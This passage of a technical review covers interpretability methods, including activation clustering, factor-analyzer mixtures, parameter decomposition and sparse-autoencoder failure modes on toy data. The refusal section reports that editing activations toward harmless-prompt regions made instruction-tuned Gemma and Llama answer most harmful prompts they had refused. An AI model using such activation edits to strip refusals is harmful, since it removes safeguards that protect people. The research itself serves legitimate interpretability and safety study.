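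Sampling at equal depth would make the comparison fairer, but it wouldn't show that activations naturally gather in clusters. K-means returns the requested number of clusters even when the points are evenly spread, and neighbouring activations will often come from similar text whether or not they form clusters. Readable clusters might also appear in an untrained network, as readable latents did for Heap and colleagues. The author lists the untrained-network control and stability across random seeds as future work.

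The author also tested whether clusters affect the model's output by replacing the last token's activation with one pointing in a centroid's direction. After "import java", a centroid for "org" made the model continue with an "org" package name. A centroid for full stops made it begin a new sentence in the middle of an old one. The author shows only these two examples and reports no success rate. The edit also replaces nearly all the information at that position, so it is closer to swapping the token than to changing one feature.

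### Exemplar Partitioning

K-means needs the number of clusters in advance. Exemplar Partitioning instead sets how close two activations must be to share a region, and the number of regions follows from the data. The method first subtracts a typical activation $\mu$ and keeps only the direction of what remains:

$$\phi(a) = \frac{a - \mu}{\|a - \mu\|_2}$$

It then processes a stream of activations. If an activation lies within the distance threshold of an existing exemplar, it joins the nearest exemplar's region. Otherwise it becomes the exemplar of a new region. Construction stops when a whole batch, usually 16,384 activations, creates no new region. The threshold is a percentile of the distances between pairs of activations in a sample, so a lower percentile gives more, smaller regions. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the tenth percentile gave 203 regions and the first gave 20,295.

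Exemplars are real activations and never move. When Rumbelow tried moving averages as centres, a few regions often drifted towards the overall mean and absorbed most of the data. Fixed exemplars make the regions depend on the order of the stream, much as an autoencoder's latents depend on the random seed. But a single run gives a good indication of which regions will reappear, through the statistic

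$$D_i = \log_{10}(n_i c_i^2)$$

where $n_i$ is the number of activations in region $i$ and $c_i$ measures how closely their directions agree. Across five orderings, the means of the fifth of regions with the highest $D_i$ had an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 with their counterparts, compared with about 0.6 for the lowest fifth.

Rumbelow's best result against sparse autoencoders is on the concept detection part of AxBench, which covers 500 concepts. For each concept, she used labelled texts to choose the best region, then tested it on new texts. Her best dictionary reached an average AUC of 0.937, compared with 0.911 for sparse autoencoder latents chosen the same way. It also took about a thousandth as many activations to build. The concepts came from descriptions of the autoencoder's own latents, which if anything should have helped the autoencoder.

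There are two reasons not to read this as evidence that regions are the right parts. A classifier that only counts words scored 0.931, so a high score on this benchmark is little evidence of how the model represents these concepts. The scoring also ignored region membership and used each region's mean as a direction, taking the highest cosine similarity between the mean and any token's activation. When Rumbelow scored the same dictionary by its exemplars, the AUC fell to 0.832.

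Rumbelow did use membership in a probing test, which compared classifiers trained on the share of a text's tokens in each region with classifiers trained on the full activations. The region-based classifiers reached 82% of the full-activation accuracy with 203 regions and 90.5% with 20,295. These percentages somewhat overstate how well the regions perform, because guessing also gets many answers right. If guessing scores 50%, the 20,295 regions keep about 80% of the full activations' advantage over guessing.

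Single labels do worse when the task is to change one property and keep the others. The RAVEL benchmark tests this, for example by checking whether an edit can change a city's country but not its language. With 203 regions, the method scored 0.06 out of 1 on RAVEL for changing the intended attribute. A label for the whole activation can be expected to struggle on this test because it does not separate the country from the language. The 203 regions also explained only about half the variance.

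Regions worked better in a study of refusal. Rumbelow built dictionaries from the last-token activations of 1,176 harmful and 1,176 harmless prompts. In the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, at the layers that separated the prompts best, at least 99% of harmful prompts fell into regions with no harmless ones. She then swapped the part of an activation associated with the harmful regions for the corresponding part of the harmless average. At layer 14, this made Gemma answer 28 of 32 harmful prompts and Llama 29. Both had previously refused all 32. Removing the harmful part without replacing it had no effect on Gemma and a smaller effect on Llama, so the position of the harmless regions mattered as well as the harmful directions.

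The same experiment also gives a reason for caution about using clusters to find mechanisms. At the layers where the regions separated the prompts best, the replacement produced answers to at most 22% of the harmful prompts, so clean separation was a poor guide to where an intervention would work.

Rumbelow also tested whether the method could find something nobody had labelled. She used 21 versions of Gemma-2-9B, each trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it, and listed the regions that contained activations from the trained version but none from the original model. In 17 versions, the secret word was among the four tokens nearest to the mean of at least one listed region. Picking that region is harder without knowing the word. A rule that used only the two regions with the most new activity found the word in 13 versions.

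### Mixtures of factor analyzers

Exemplar Partitioning and k-means discard the differences between activations in the same region. A mixture of factor analyzers keeps some of them, by adding a few directions of variation around each centroid. Shafran and colleagues model an activation in region $k$ as

$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \epsilon$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the centroid, $W_k$ is a matrix whose columns are that region's directions, $z$ is a short list of coordinates, and $\epsilon$ is noise that is independent in each dimension. The team used ten directions per region. A centroid might represent the word "National", with local directions that separate sports leagues from government committees.

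The regions are Gaussian clouds with soft edges. The probability that activation $x$ belongs to region $k$ is

$$r_k(x) = \frac{\pi_k\,\mathcal{N}(x;\,\mu_k, C_k)}{\sum_i \pi_i\,\mathcal{N}(x;\,\mu_i, C_i)}, \qquad C_k = W_k W_k^\top + \Psi$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of activations expected in region $k$, $\mathcal{N}$ is the Gaussian density, and $\Psi$ contains the noise variances. The reconstruction averages over the regions:

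$$\hat x = \sum_k r_k(x)\,(\mu_k + W_k \hat z_k)$$

where $\hat z_k$ is the best estimate of the coordinates in region $k$. In the examples the team plots, one region supplies nearly everything, so the description reduces to a centroid plus an offset. Training starts from k-means centroids and adjusts all the parameters to make the observed activations as probable as possible.

The model selects one region, as clustering does, and adds up directions inside it, as sparse sums do. Rotating the columns of $W_k$ leaves the model unchanged, so the individual directions have no fixed meaning and only the subspace they span is well defined. Sparse autoencoders have the same ambiguity when several features share a plane, but there it appears as latents that change from run to run.

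The team trained mixtures of about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions on 100 million activations from each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their mean squared reconstruction errors, with the largest mixtures, were:

| Model and layer | Sparse autoencoder | Mixture | K-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 6 | 0.592 | 0.800 | 1.104 |
| Gemma, layer 18 | 4.595 | 4.477 | 5.966 |
| Llama, layer 8 | 0.023 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
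| Llama, layer 22 | 0.038 | 0.045 | 0.066 |

Shafran and colleagues write that the sparse autoencoders had lower error than the mixture in every setting, but their figures show that the mixture had lower error in two of the four layers. At Llama's layer 8, even k-means with 1,000 clusters had less than a third of the autoencoder's error, which suggests a problem with the autoencoder or the comparison at that layer.

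The gap between k-means and the mixture is more informative about the activations. Adding ten directions per region reduced the error by about a quarter to a third. If the variation inside a region were spread evenly over Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, ten directions would capture only about 0.4% of it. Variation inside a region is therefore far more concentrated than in toy data with many independent features and random directions. But some of this concentration might be common to all regions. Testing that would require measuring the reconstruction error of a mixture whose regions all share the same ten directions.

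The team scored the mixture's parts at 0.96 for interpretability and the autoencoder's at 0.29. The score is the share of a reconstruction, measured by the lengths of its parts, that annotators or a language model considered interpretable. However, the team used a different test for each method. An autoencoder latent passed if its published Neuronpedia description related to the current text, while a mixture offset passed if the activation's nearest neighbours in the region shared a concept that the farthest points lacked. A good latent can have a poor published description, so some of the gap probably comes from the descriptions.

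The editing results are more informative because they include controls. The team trained a selector to choose which parts of the mixture to copy from one prompt to another, and measured how often the model's answer changed as intended. On the RAVEL tasks for both models, the mixture beat the sparse autoencoder by about 4 to 14 points. On a multiple-choice task, where the edit had to change the model's record of which option was correct, the mixture scored 80.2 against the autoencoder's 64.9 on Gemma, and 70.5 against 65.6 on Llama. The comparison favours the mixtures somewhat, since the team trained them on the benchmark's own training examples and reported results from the best settings.

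On RAVEL, a single factor analyzer with no separate regions did as well as the mixture, so the RAVEL results are not evidence for regions. On the multiple-choice task, the single factor analyzer scored only about 35 on each model. Using only the centroids also did badly, scoring 39 on Gemma. That task needed both separate regions and directions within them. This is the study's best evidence that the combination captures something neither part does alone.

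Steering also favoured the mixture over sparse autoencoders in most settings, and roughly doubled the median score on Gemma. The two interventions differ, however. For the autoencoder, the team added a latent's direction to the activation. For the mixture, they moved the activation part of the way to a centroid:

$$x' = (1-\alpha)x + \alpha\mu_k$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, this replaces the whole activation, as in the Qwen experiment. Prompting the model to discuss the topic worked better than either method.

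One concept often spans several neighbouring regions. Of the 670 regions examined, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest regions. Emotion, for example, was split across several regions, including one for happiness and one for surprise. Someone who wants a single part for "emotion" would have to group these regions afterwards, much as users of a large sparse dictionary have to group latents that have split.

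### Hybrids of clusters and sums

Semi-nonnegative matrix factorization keeps the sum but uses few parts. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, put a layer's MLP activations into a matrix $A$, with one column per token, and approximate it as

$$A \approx ZY, \qquad Y \ge 0$$

Each column of $Z$ is a feature built from a small set of neurons, and each column of $Y$ gives the amount of each feature in one token. If each column of $Y$ had a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, this would be k-means. Allowing several positive entries lets a token combine several features. With only 100 to 400 features, the method detected concepts about as well as public sparse autoencoders and steered the model better. Related features also shared neurons. For example, the features for the days of the week had a common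 core of neurons, plus a few that distinguished the days.

Another hybrid clusters the directions a sparse autoencoder has learned. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) groups latents whose directions lie close to a shared low-dimensional subspace. The algorithm works like k-means, except that each cluster has a subspace instead of a centroid. This could recover multidimensional features that an autoencoder would divide among several latents.

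### Tests with known answers

Levinson's method has the clearest toy test in this group. He trained a small transformer on sequences from five independent processes, each of which moves between hidden states and emits symbols that depend on the current state. To predict the next symbol, the transformer must track how likely each hidden state is. Earlier work had shown that such models represent these probabilities as positions in a simplex (a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent) with one corner for each state. The method found all five structures without labels, and the coordinates it recovered explained an average of 61% of the variance in the true ones.

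Levinson then applied it to layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and found 13 groups of latents that might form a simplex. The main test was whether position in the simplex predicted the next token better than any single latent in the group. It did in five of the 13 groups, on at least one of two sets of samples, and in none of the three control groups made by shuffling latents at random. But three controls are too few to rule out chance, since all three would fail about 23% of the time even if random groups passed as often as real ones. The steering results were even less decisive, with the best real group scoring 0.42 and the random groups up to 0.36. That real group, which seems to distinguish first, second and third person, was the only one with both a predictive advantage and a high steering score. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

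An older precedent for ordinary clustering dates from 1990, when Jeffrey Elman trained a small network to predict the next word in sentences of two or three words, then clustered its activations. Nouns and verbs formed separate groups, nouns split into animate and inanimate, and verbs split by whether they took an object, although the network was never given these categories. More recently, *Mechanistic interpretability through clustering* groups the activations of a small transformer that adds four-digit numbers, and presents clusters for selecting digits and handling carries. Both tasks are simple enough to make the groups plausible, but neither study provides a recovery score like those for sparse autoencoders on toy data.

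Rumbelow tested Exemplar Partitioning on prompts with two known factors, a colour in brackets and a different colour at the end. Each prompt also contained a number, as in "40 (blue) red". Three colours gave six ordered pairs. She took Gemma-2-2B's activation at the last word and varied the threshold. A coarse setting produced three regions, one for each final colour, and a finer setting separated the six pairs almost perfectly. No setting she reports produced a region for the bracketed colour alone. The problem from the table of feature combinations therefore also appears in a real model, where finer regions correspond to combinations of features instead of individual features.

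An analyst can still recover the bracketed colour, which the single label hides, by reading the distances to all the regions. With three regions, the nearest always matched the final colour and the second nearest matched the bracketed one. The distances don't show how the two colours combine in the activation, however. This is also not strictly a toy-data test, because Rumbelow knew which colours were in the prompt but not how Gemma represents them.

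The main results for k-means, mixtures of factor analyzers and semi-nonnegative factorization come from language models, where the right answer is unknown. Two toy tests would resolve much of this uncertainty for the mixtures. The first would draw activations from known centroids and local directions, then measure how many the method recovers and whether it finds the right number of regions when that number isn't supplied. The second would run the method on the 2022 data, which are free sums with no regions. A mixture would still return as many regions as the experimenter asked for, and annotators might still find them readable. Until someone runs the second test, nobody knows how much of the readability on Gemma and Llama comes from regions in the models and how much comes from the method, which divides any space into neighbourhoods.

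## The case for decomposing weights instead of activations

Sums of features and regions of activation space both describe activations, which are the results of a computation that the weights carry out. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decompose the weights instead because, they argue, a good description of the results need not match the parts that produce them. Two of the team, Lee Sharkey and Dan Braun, also ran the 2022 autoencoder experiment.

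The objection to decomposing activations is easiest to see with transcoders. A transcoder's layer is much wider than the MLP it approximates and often has a different nonlinearity, so it can compute things the MLP could not and may produce the same outputs through a different computation. It also gives no direct way to edit the model, because finding a latent doesn't reveal which weights to change. The parts of a weight decomposition stay closer to the network, since any combination of them is a possible set of weights for the same architecture.

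### Attribution-based decomposition

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced the first method in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation where they worked, announced it with the remark that decomposing activations layer by layer "may not be the way to go". Braun and colleagues assume that a network doesn't need all its weights on every input. If a model has stored the fact that the sky is blue, some combination of weights, perhaps spread over several layers, should hold that fact, and deleting this combination shouldn't change the output on text that doesn't use the fact. They call such a combination a parameter component.

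In the pentagon model, the components are the columns of $W$:

$$W = \sum_{c=1}^{5} w_c\, e_c^\top$$

Here $w_c$ is column $c$, and $e_c$ is a vector that picks out input $c$. If only feature 1 is present, deleting the other four columns leaves the activation exactly the same. The readings along the other four features change from 0.31 or −0.81 to zero, but the bias and the ReLU would have made them zero anyway. Singular value decomposition, the standard way to split a matrix, can't find these five parts because it returns at most as many parts as the matrix's smaller dimension, which here is two.

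Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) looks for such components by training a set of candidates, each as large as the whole network, to add up to the network's weights. For each input, it uses gradients to estimate how much each candidate contributes to the output. It then runs the network with only the $k$ largest contributors and trains them to reproduce the original output. A further penalty favours components that involve few directions and few layers.

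The learned columns had an average cosine similarity with the true ones of 0.998 on the pentagon model and 0.996 on a model with 40 features in 10 dimensions. They were also too short, by about 11% on the pentagon model and 6% on the larger one, so weight decomposition also produced the shrinkage familiar from sparse autoencoders. Training on the pentagon model was brittle and needed a special adjustment.

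A harder toy model has to compute $x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ for each of 100 inputs with only 50 neurons, so it spreads each function over several neurons. APD found a component for each function. To test these components, Braun and colleagues removed half of them at random. The error rose only a little if the components for the active inputs remained, and a lot if they were among those removed. Some components also partly computed a second function, and this was more common when the neurons were split between two layers.

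APD was unlikely to scale to language models. Storing ten thousand components of a 67-million-parameter model would take 670 billion numbers. The experimenter must also choose $k$ without knowing how many mechanisms an input uses.

### Rank-one parts and random removal

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD) replaces the full-size components with rank-one matrices of the form $U_c V_c^\top$. Each component projects the activation onto one direction, $V_c$, and produces output along another, $U_c$. A weight matrix can have more components than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

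SPD also drops $k$ and the gradient estimates. A second network predicts the causal importance $g_c$ of each part for the current input, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training then rebuilds each weight matrix as

$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, U_c V_c^\top, \qquad m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\, r_c$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A part with importance 1 always stays in full. A part with importance 0 can end up at any strength from nothing to full. The network must give its original output despite these random removals, while a penalty on the $g_c$ pushes the second network to mark as few parts as possible as important. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, from the interpretability company that the team later joined, likens this to Jenga, where players look for blocks they can pull out without bringing down the tower.

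SPD recovered the columns of both superposition models with a cosine similarity of 1.000 and almost no shrinkage. On the 50-neuron model, its result differed from APD's for the matrix that carries the neurons' outputs back to the residual stream. APD had found about 100 components, one for each function, while SPD found 50 rank-one parts that seemed to work together as a single component on every input. The SPD team attributes APD's result to a badly chosen $k$, but says it was unsure beforehand which answer was right, so the ground truth was not known for every matrix even in a toy model whose task the researchers had designed.

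To test for feature splitting, the team inserted an identity matrix, which passes its input on unchanged, into the middle of the pentagon model. An activation dictionary could keep adding latents for particular inputs to this matrix, but weight parts can't split this way as easily. Suppose three common inputs $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ point 120 degrees apart, and each gets its own part. To handle its input alone, each part must be $f_i f_i^\top$ at full strength, but then the three parts add up to 1.5 times the identity instead of the identity. SPD had 20 parts available for each matrix and correctly used five for $W$ and two for the identity. APD failed this test.

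In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) adapted SPD to transformers. They first recovered the expected two-step circuit from a toy model of induction, in which a transformer continues a repeated sequence by finding the previous occurrence of the current token and copying the token that followed it. They then applied the method to only one layer of GPT-2 small and found parts for concepts such as "golf" and "basketball". Bushnaq and colleagues point out that nobody had measured whether the unimportant parts could still be removed in the worst case.

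### Four requirements and an adversary

The method of Bushnaq and colleagues, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), builds on SPD. It has four requirements:

- The parts must sum to the weights. Anything they miss goes into a remainder, which training keeps small and which must always be removable.
- Few parts should matter on any one input, which again means penalising their causal importance.
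- The unimportant parts must be removable in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output.
- Each part should be simple.

A rank-one part can still do two unrelated jobs, for example one when its reading is positive and another when it is negative. The penalty on importance is no lower when these jobs are separated. VPD therefore adds a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of tokens on which a part matters. For a part that matters fully on $n$ tokens in a batch, the added penalty is proportional to $n \log_2(1+n)$. This expression is about 4,609 for one part that matters on 512 tokens, but about 4,099 in total for two parts that matter on 256 tokens each, so training now favours the split.

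The third requirement rules out decompositions that are lookup tables. One could invent a separate set of weights that gives the right output for each text, and mark only that set as important there. This would reproduce the model's outputs perfectly without anyone looking inside it. Such a decomposition would pass a test that removes all the other sets at once, but fail one that leaves some of them in, because they would interfere with the output.

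Random removals can miss such faults. Suppose 1,000 supposedly unimportant parts each push the output by 1, half of them up and half down. If each part is scaled by a random factor between 0 and 1, the errors mostly cancel, leaving a typical total error of about 9. An adversary that keeps every upward push and removes every downward one produces an error of 500. VPD therefore uses both random removals and removals optimised to do the most damage.

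An unrestricted adversary would be too strict, though. In superposition, inactive mechanisms add a little interference to every computation, and the adversary could make interference that normally cancels out add up instead. This interference varies from text to text, while a real fault in the decomposition should affect many texts. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the adversary use the same removals for every text in a batch when they evaluate a decomposition.

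### Decomposing a whole language model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters, about the size of the smallest Pythia model, and decomposed all 24 weight matrices other than the token embeddings. Of the 38,912 parts available, 9,972 were live at the end, and an average of 205 mattered on any one token. The network that predicts causal importance is much larger than the decomposed model, with roughly 540 million parameters based on the dimensions they give.

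Bricken and colleagues' warning about overly powerful methods would apply to an encoder of that size. But this network can only turn down the model's own parts, and the adversary is meant to detect when it turns down parts that matter. How much the decomposition proves therefore depends on how well it withstands the adversary.

Without an adversary, it reproduces the model fairly well. The last column gives the share of the model's training after which it predicted equally well:

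| Weights used | Prediction loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant parts at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with some importance | 2.94 | 12% |

Gao and colleagues' GPT-4 autoencoder scored 10% on a similar measure while replacing only one layer. The two models differ too much for an exact comparison, but the weight decomposition's fit is respectable given that it covers the whole network.

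The results under attack are much worse. After 20 steps of adversarial optimisation, the predictions had a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original ones (identical predictions would give zero). After 80 steps it was 3.8, and after 160 it was 25. Spreading probability evenly over all 50,277 tokens would give at most about 10.8, so by then the damaged model was confidently wrong. Bushnaq and colleagues reply that robustness to removals nobody would make in practice is unnecessary, and they expect that much more robustness is achievable. For now, the decomposition does not meet the method's own third requirement, so calling the parts mechanisms is premature.

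Tests on individual parts still support the claim that a network's functional units can span several of its visible components. Attention, the step that moves information between tokens, runs in six parallel heads in each layer of this model. In many language models, one head mostly looks at the previous token, and researchers usually treat that head as the unit responsible for this. VPD found a pair of parts in the second layer that interact across several heads at once, most strongly over short distances. Removing one of the pair sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other parts of the same matrix had little effect.

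### Clustering parts into components

Each rank-one part belongs to one matrix, but a mechanism may need several parts or several layers, as with the 50 parts in the toy model. SPD's toy models were simple enough for the researchers to group the parts by eye. VPD uses an algorithm to merge parts that tend to matter on the same tokens, as long as merging shortens the overall description. One merged component joins parts from two attention layers that respond to an opening angle bracket.

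The algorithm compares the importance of parts only at the same token, so it could miss the link between the two sides of an induction circuit, which work on different tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune it carefully and rarely used it, because the single parts were already readable. But a readable part is not necessarily a whole mechanism, and most of their analysis is of single parts that may still need to be combined.

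### Comparison with transcoders

To compare VPD with transcoders, the team replaced all four MLPs at once, using either one transcoder per layer or cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can write to several layers. For a given number of active parts, VPD increased the model's prediction loss less than the transcoders did, under all three ways of counting parts. But VPD was trained to preserve the model's final output, while the transcoders were trained to imitate each layer separately. When the team trained the methods on matching objectives, VPD no longer had a clear lead, though it was still more robust when the evaluation differed from the training.

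In the readability test, a language model tried to pick out the one text in a set on which a part was inactive. VPD's parts did about as well as ordinary transcoder latents once the team ignored importance values below 0.1, and better than latents from transcoders trained on the final output.

The methods differed more clearly on the test for feature splitting. The team ran VPD with between half and four times the original number of available parts, and between 6,500 and 7,000 were live each time (using a different cut-off from the count of 9,972). The number of live transcoder latents grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size. VPD leaves spare parts unused on both the identity matrix and the language model, so the dead-latent diagnostic that failed for autoencoders in 2022 has transferred here. The stable count may still be wrong, because the penalties also affect which parts survive.

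### Editing the model by hand

A part's separate reading and writing directions make it possible to edit the model directly. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a part in the third layer that mattered on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in a smiley. They kept its reading direction and replaced what it writes with

$$U' = -\alpha\, \frac{u_o}{\|u_o\|}$$

where $u_o$ is the direction that raises the score of the letter "o", and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The minus sign is needed because this part's readings are negative on emoticons. The edited model completed emoticons with a surprised face, and colons elsewhere kept most of their usual continuations.

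The edit had the effect that the part's description predicted, which is evidence about mechanism. It was less impressive as an engineering method, since LoRA fine-tuning on 947 examples changed the emoticons with fewer side effects, both near the emoticon and in other text. With only ten examples, LoRA still had fewer side effects near the emoticon but more elsewhere. The team acknowledges that it cherry-picked a task involving only a few parts, which did little else.

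### How many parts a computation has

Other computations were harder to isolate. After an opening angle bracket followed by "u , v", the model predicts a closing bracket with a probability of 0.55. Removing two MLP parts together lowers this to 0.05. A graph of 14 parts predicts the bracket when every other part is switched off, but it fails completely when an adversary chooses which of the other parts to switch back on. For a shorter version of the same prompt, a graph selected with adversarial removals needed 162 parts.

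Both graphs describe how information flows through the parts, but neither can be used to calculate the output without the original model. The choice between them depends partly on how much accuracy one will give up for a shorter description. Bushnaq and colleagues accept that importance is a matter of degree, and suggest a future version could offer descriptions of different lengths. On that view, the average of 205 parts per token reflects a chosen balance between length and accuracy rather than a count of the model's mechanisms.

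This makes "ground truth" harder to define than it was for the pentagon, where each column served one input. Bushnaq and colleagues say that parts meeting all four requirements would be strong candidates for a network's ground-truth mechanisms. They add in a footnote that this assumes such mechanisms exist in non-toy networks. Their experiments can't show whether they do, and the evidence so far comes from one small model.

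## How toy data differ from real activations

A method's success on toy data is evidence about language models only if the toy data resemble real activations in the ways that affect the method. The simplest toy data assume that features occur independently, that they are about equally common, that none is a special case of another, that each has a single direction, and that activations contain nothing except features. Real activations probably violate all five assumptions. Sharkey and colleagues suspected some of these differences in 2022, and researchers have since built toy cases that drop one or more of the assumptions to see what goes wrong.

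### Features that occur together

A word in a text has both a meaning and a grammatical role, so features often occur in combination. Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, studied the smallest case of this, which can be pictured as two colours and two shapes. Every input has one colour and one shape, and all four combinations are equally common. Their toy network had a two-dimensional activation, with the two colours stored as opposite directions on one axis and the two shapes as opposite directions on the other.

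A sparse autoencoder that recovered these features would have latents pointing up, down, left and right. The trained autoencoders nearly always learned diagonal latents instead, one for each combination of features, such as "red circle". Changing the learning rate or the L1 penalty did not reliably fix this.

The penalty favours the diagonals because they rebuild the activation with less total activity on average. If the colour has strength $a$ and the shape has strength $b$, the total is $a + b$ for latents that match the true features and $\sqrt{2}\max(a, b)$ for the diagonal latents. When both strengths are 1, the totals are 2 and 1.41. When the strengths vary independently between 0 and 1, the totals average 1 and 0.94, so the diagonals keep a small advantage. The researchers found composed latents in both cases and were surprised that they were cleaner when the strengths varied.

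In the next version of the data, 75% of inputs contained a colour or a shape alone. With independent strengths, the same arithmetic gives an average penalty of 0.63 for the true features and 0.77 for the diagonals. More autoencoders found the true features, but many still did not. The penalty alone does not explain these failures, so training probably also gets stuck in poor solutions. An extra penalty on similar directions did not help, because the diagonals are exactly as far apart as the true features.

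The example is unusually favourable to composed latents because it has as many combinations as features. With ten colours and ten shapes, there would be 100 combinations but only 20 features, and each combination would be a tenth as common as each feature. Anders and colleagues expect autoencoders to find the true features in such cases. They are less sure that this would happen when two particular features almost always occur together.

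There is some evidence of composed latents in language models. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Leask and others trained a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 learned directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. With about four latents active per direction, it explained 55% of the variance. One would expect this if many of the original latents were combinations, but the experiment did not test whether GPT-2 itself uses the smaller parts.

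Dictionaries with too few latents can also mix features because the features are correlated. If two features usually occur together and only one latent is available for them, a direction between the two gives the lowest reconstruction error, an effect researchers call hedging. Shi and colleagues note that some toy networks themselves merge correlated features, in which case a merged latent describes the network correctly even though it doesn't match the experimenter's list of features.

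### Features that are special cases of others

Many concepts form hierarchies. Every golden retriever is a dog, so a feature for the breed should be present only when the feature for dogs is. A sparse autoencoder trained on such data can fail through absorption, in which it activates fewer latents by leaving the general latent off whenever a more specific one is on.

Suppose the direction $(1, 0)$ represents "begins with S" and $(0, 1)$ represents the word "short". Out of 20 words beginning with S, five are "short". The activation is $(1, 0)$ for the other 15 and $(1, 1)$ for "short". Two dictionaries can rebuild all 20 activations perfectly:

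| | Correct dictionary | Absorbing dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the "S" latent | $(1, 0)$ | $(1, 0)$ |
| Direction of the "short" latent | $(0, 1)$ | $(1, 1)$ |
| Active on the other S words | "S" | "S" |
| Active on "short" | "S" and "short" | "short" only |
| Total activity over 20 words | 25 | 20 |

In the absorbing dictionary, the encoder computes the "S" latent as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, which is 1 for the other S words and 0 for "short". If every direction must have length one, the "short" latent needs an activation of 1.41 and the total rises to about 22, still less than 25. The penalty therefore favours a dictionary whose "S" latent misses a quarter of the words beginning with S. Someone who checked only the words that activate this latent would see nothing wrong, because they all begin with S. The two feature directions are at right angles, so absorption does not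 require superposition.

The example copies a case from Gemma-2-2B that Shi and colleagues take from *A is for Absorption*, by Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues. A latent for words beginning with S did not activate on "short", but a latent for that word did. Removing the "short" latent lowered the correct first letter's score, relative to the average for the wrong letters, by more than 6, while removing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. The effect disappeared when the experimenters first removed the part of the latent's direction that represented the letter, so the "short" latent was carrying the general feature of beginning with S.

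Across many dictionaries, average absorption rates reached about 35%, and were higher for larger and sparser dictionaries. The rates depend on hand-chosen thresholds and were measured only for spelling. It is still unclear how common absorption is for concepts that matter more to users, such as deception.

Matryoshka autoencoders discourage absorption by nesting their dictionaries. If the smallest dictionary contains the "S" latent but not the "short" latent, it has to reconstruct "short" without the "short" latent, so leaving the "S" latent off causes a large error. This seems to work on language models. On the benchmark SAEBench, increasing dictionaries from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents made absorption worse for every design compared except Matryoshka. But the nesting imposes a hierarchy, so finding a hierarchy in the dictionary is not evidence that the model has it.

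Hierarchy also complicates feature splitting. The eleven San Francisco latents in the largest Claude dictionary might represent finer distinctions that the model makes, or they might be a product of the training loss. Shi and colleagues describe a calculation by Makelov and others on data from two round Gaussian clouds in 100 dimensions, where the only feature was which cloud a point belonged to. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two, for penalties up to about 7. This is close to the control that a commenter proposed in 2022, and it supports the commenter's worry that splitting can lower an autoencoder's loss even when the data contain no finer features.

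### Features that need more than one direction

The days of the week form a cycle, so Sunday is as close to Monday as Tuesday is. A single direction cannot record a position on a circle, because almost every value along it matches two points on the circle. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days and months in circles.

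Larger models seem to use the circles. Shi and colleagues report that in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, copying only the circular part of an activation from one prompt to another had most of the effect of copying the whole layer. GPT-2 also has clean circles but answered only 8 of 49 questions about days correctly, so a clean circle does not show that a model can use it. The circles could also arise from separate one-dimensional features for each month, since compressing twelve such features, with neighbouring months correlated, produces a similar circle.

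If the circle is a single feature, a sparse autoencoder has trouble with it. Suppose only one latent may be active at a time. Each latent can represent only points close to its own direction, so reconstructing the whole circle to within 10% of its radius takes 32 latents, and 1% takes about 315. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general version. For a feature of dimension $d$ with at most $k < d$ active latents, the number of latents needed is at least

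$$N \ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

where $t$ is the length of the activation, $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error and $C$ is a constant that does not depend on the error. For a five-dimensional feature and one active latent, the exponent is 4, so making the error ten times smaller multiplies this minimum by 10,000.

Allowing more active latents removes this obstacle, but an L1 penalty can still cause splitting. Four latents pointing up, down, left and right can reconstruct every point on a circle of radius one, and their total activity averages 1.27. Adding the four diagonals doesn't improve the reconstruction, but it reduces the penalty by lowering that average to 1.05. Dalili and Mahdavi show that extra directions always lower the loss in this way when the feature covers a whole sphere and the penalty is not too large. Their proof does not cover TopK, which has no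 L1 penalty.

One proposal is to switch directions on and off in groups, so that one group can represent a whole circle. Among the groups selected for responding to month names in Mistral-7B, two accounted for 67% of the activity on those names. Among ordinary latents selected the same way, the twelve most important accounted for only 28%. Grouping also reduced absorption but worsened reconstruction.

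In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) extended the question from circles to manifolds, meaning curved shapes with few dimensions. Their toy data contained 48 known shapes, including spheres, spirals and Möbius strips, embedded in 128 dimensions. Each data vector was the sum of points from a few of these shapes. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 latents and varied how many latents could be active.

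With very few active latents, each shape was split among unrelated groups of latents. With about four, a small fixed group covered each shape, which is the desired result. With more, many redundant latents were active at every point and none meant much alone, an outcome Bhalla and colleagues call dilution.

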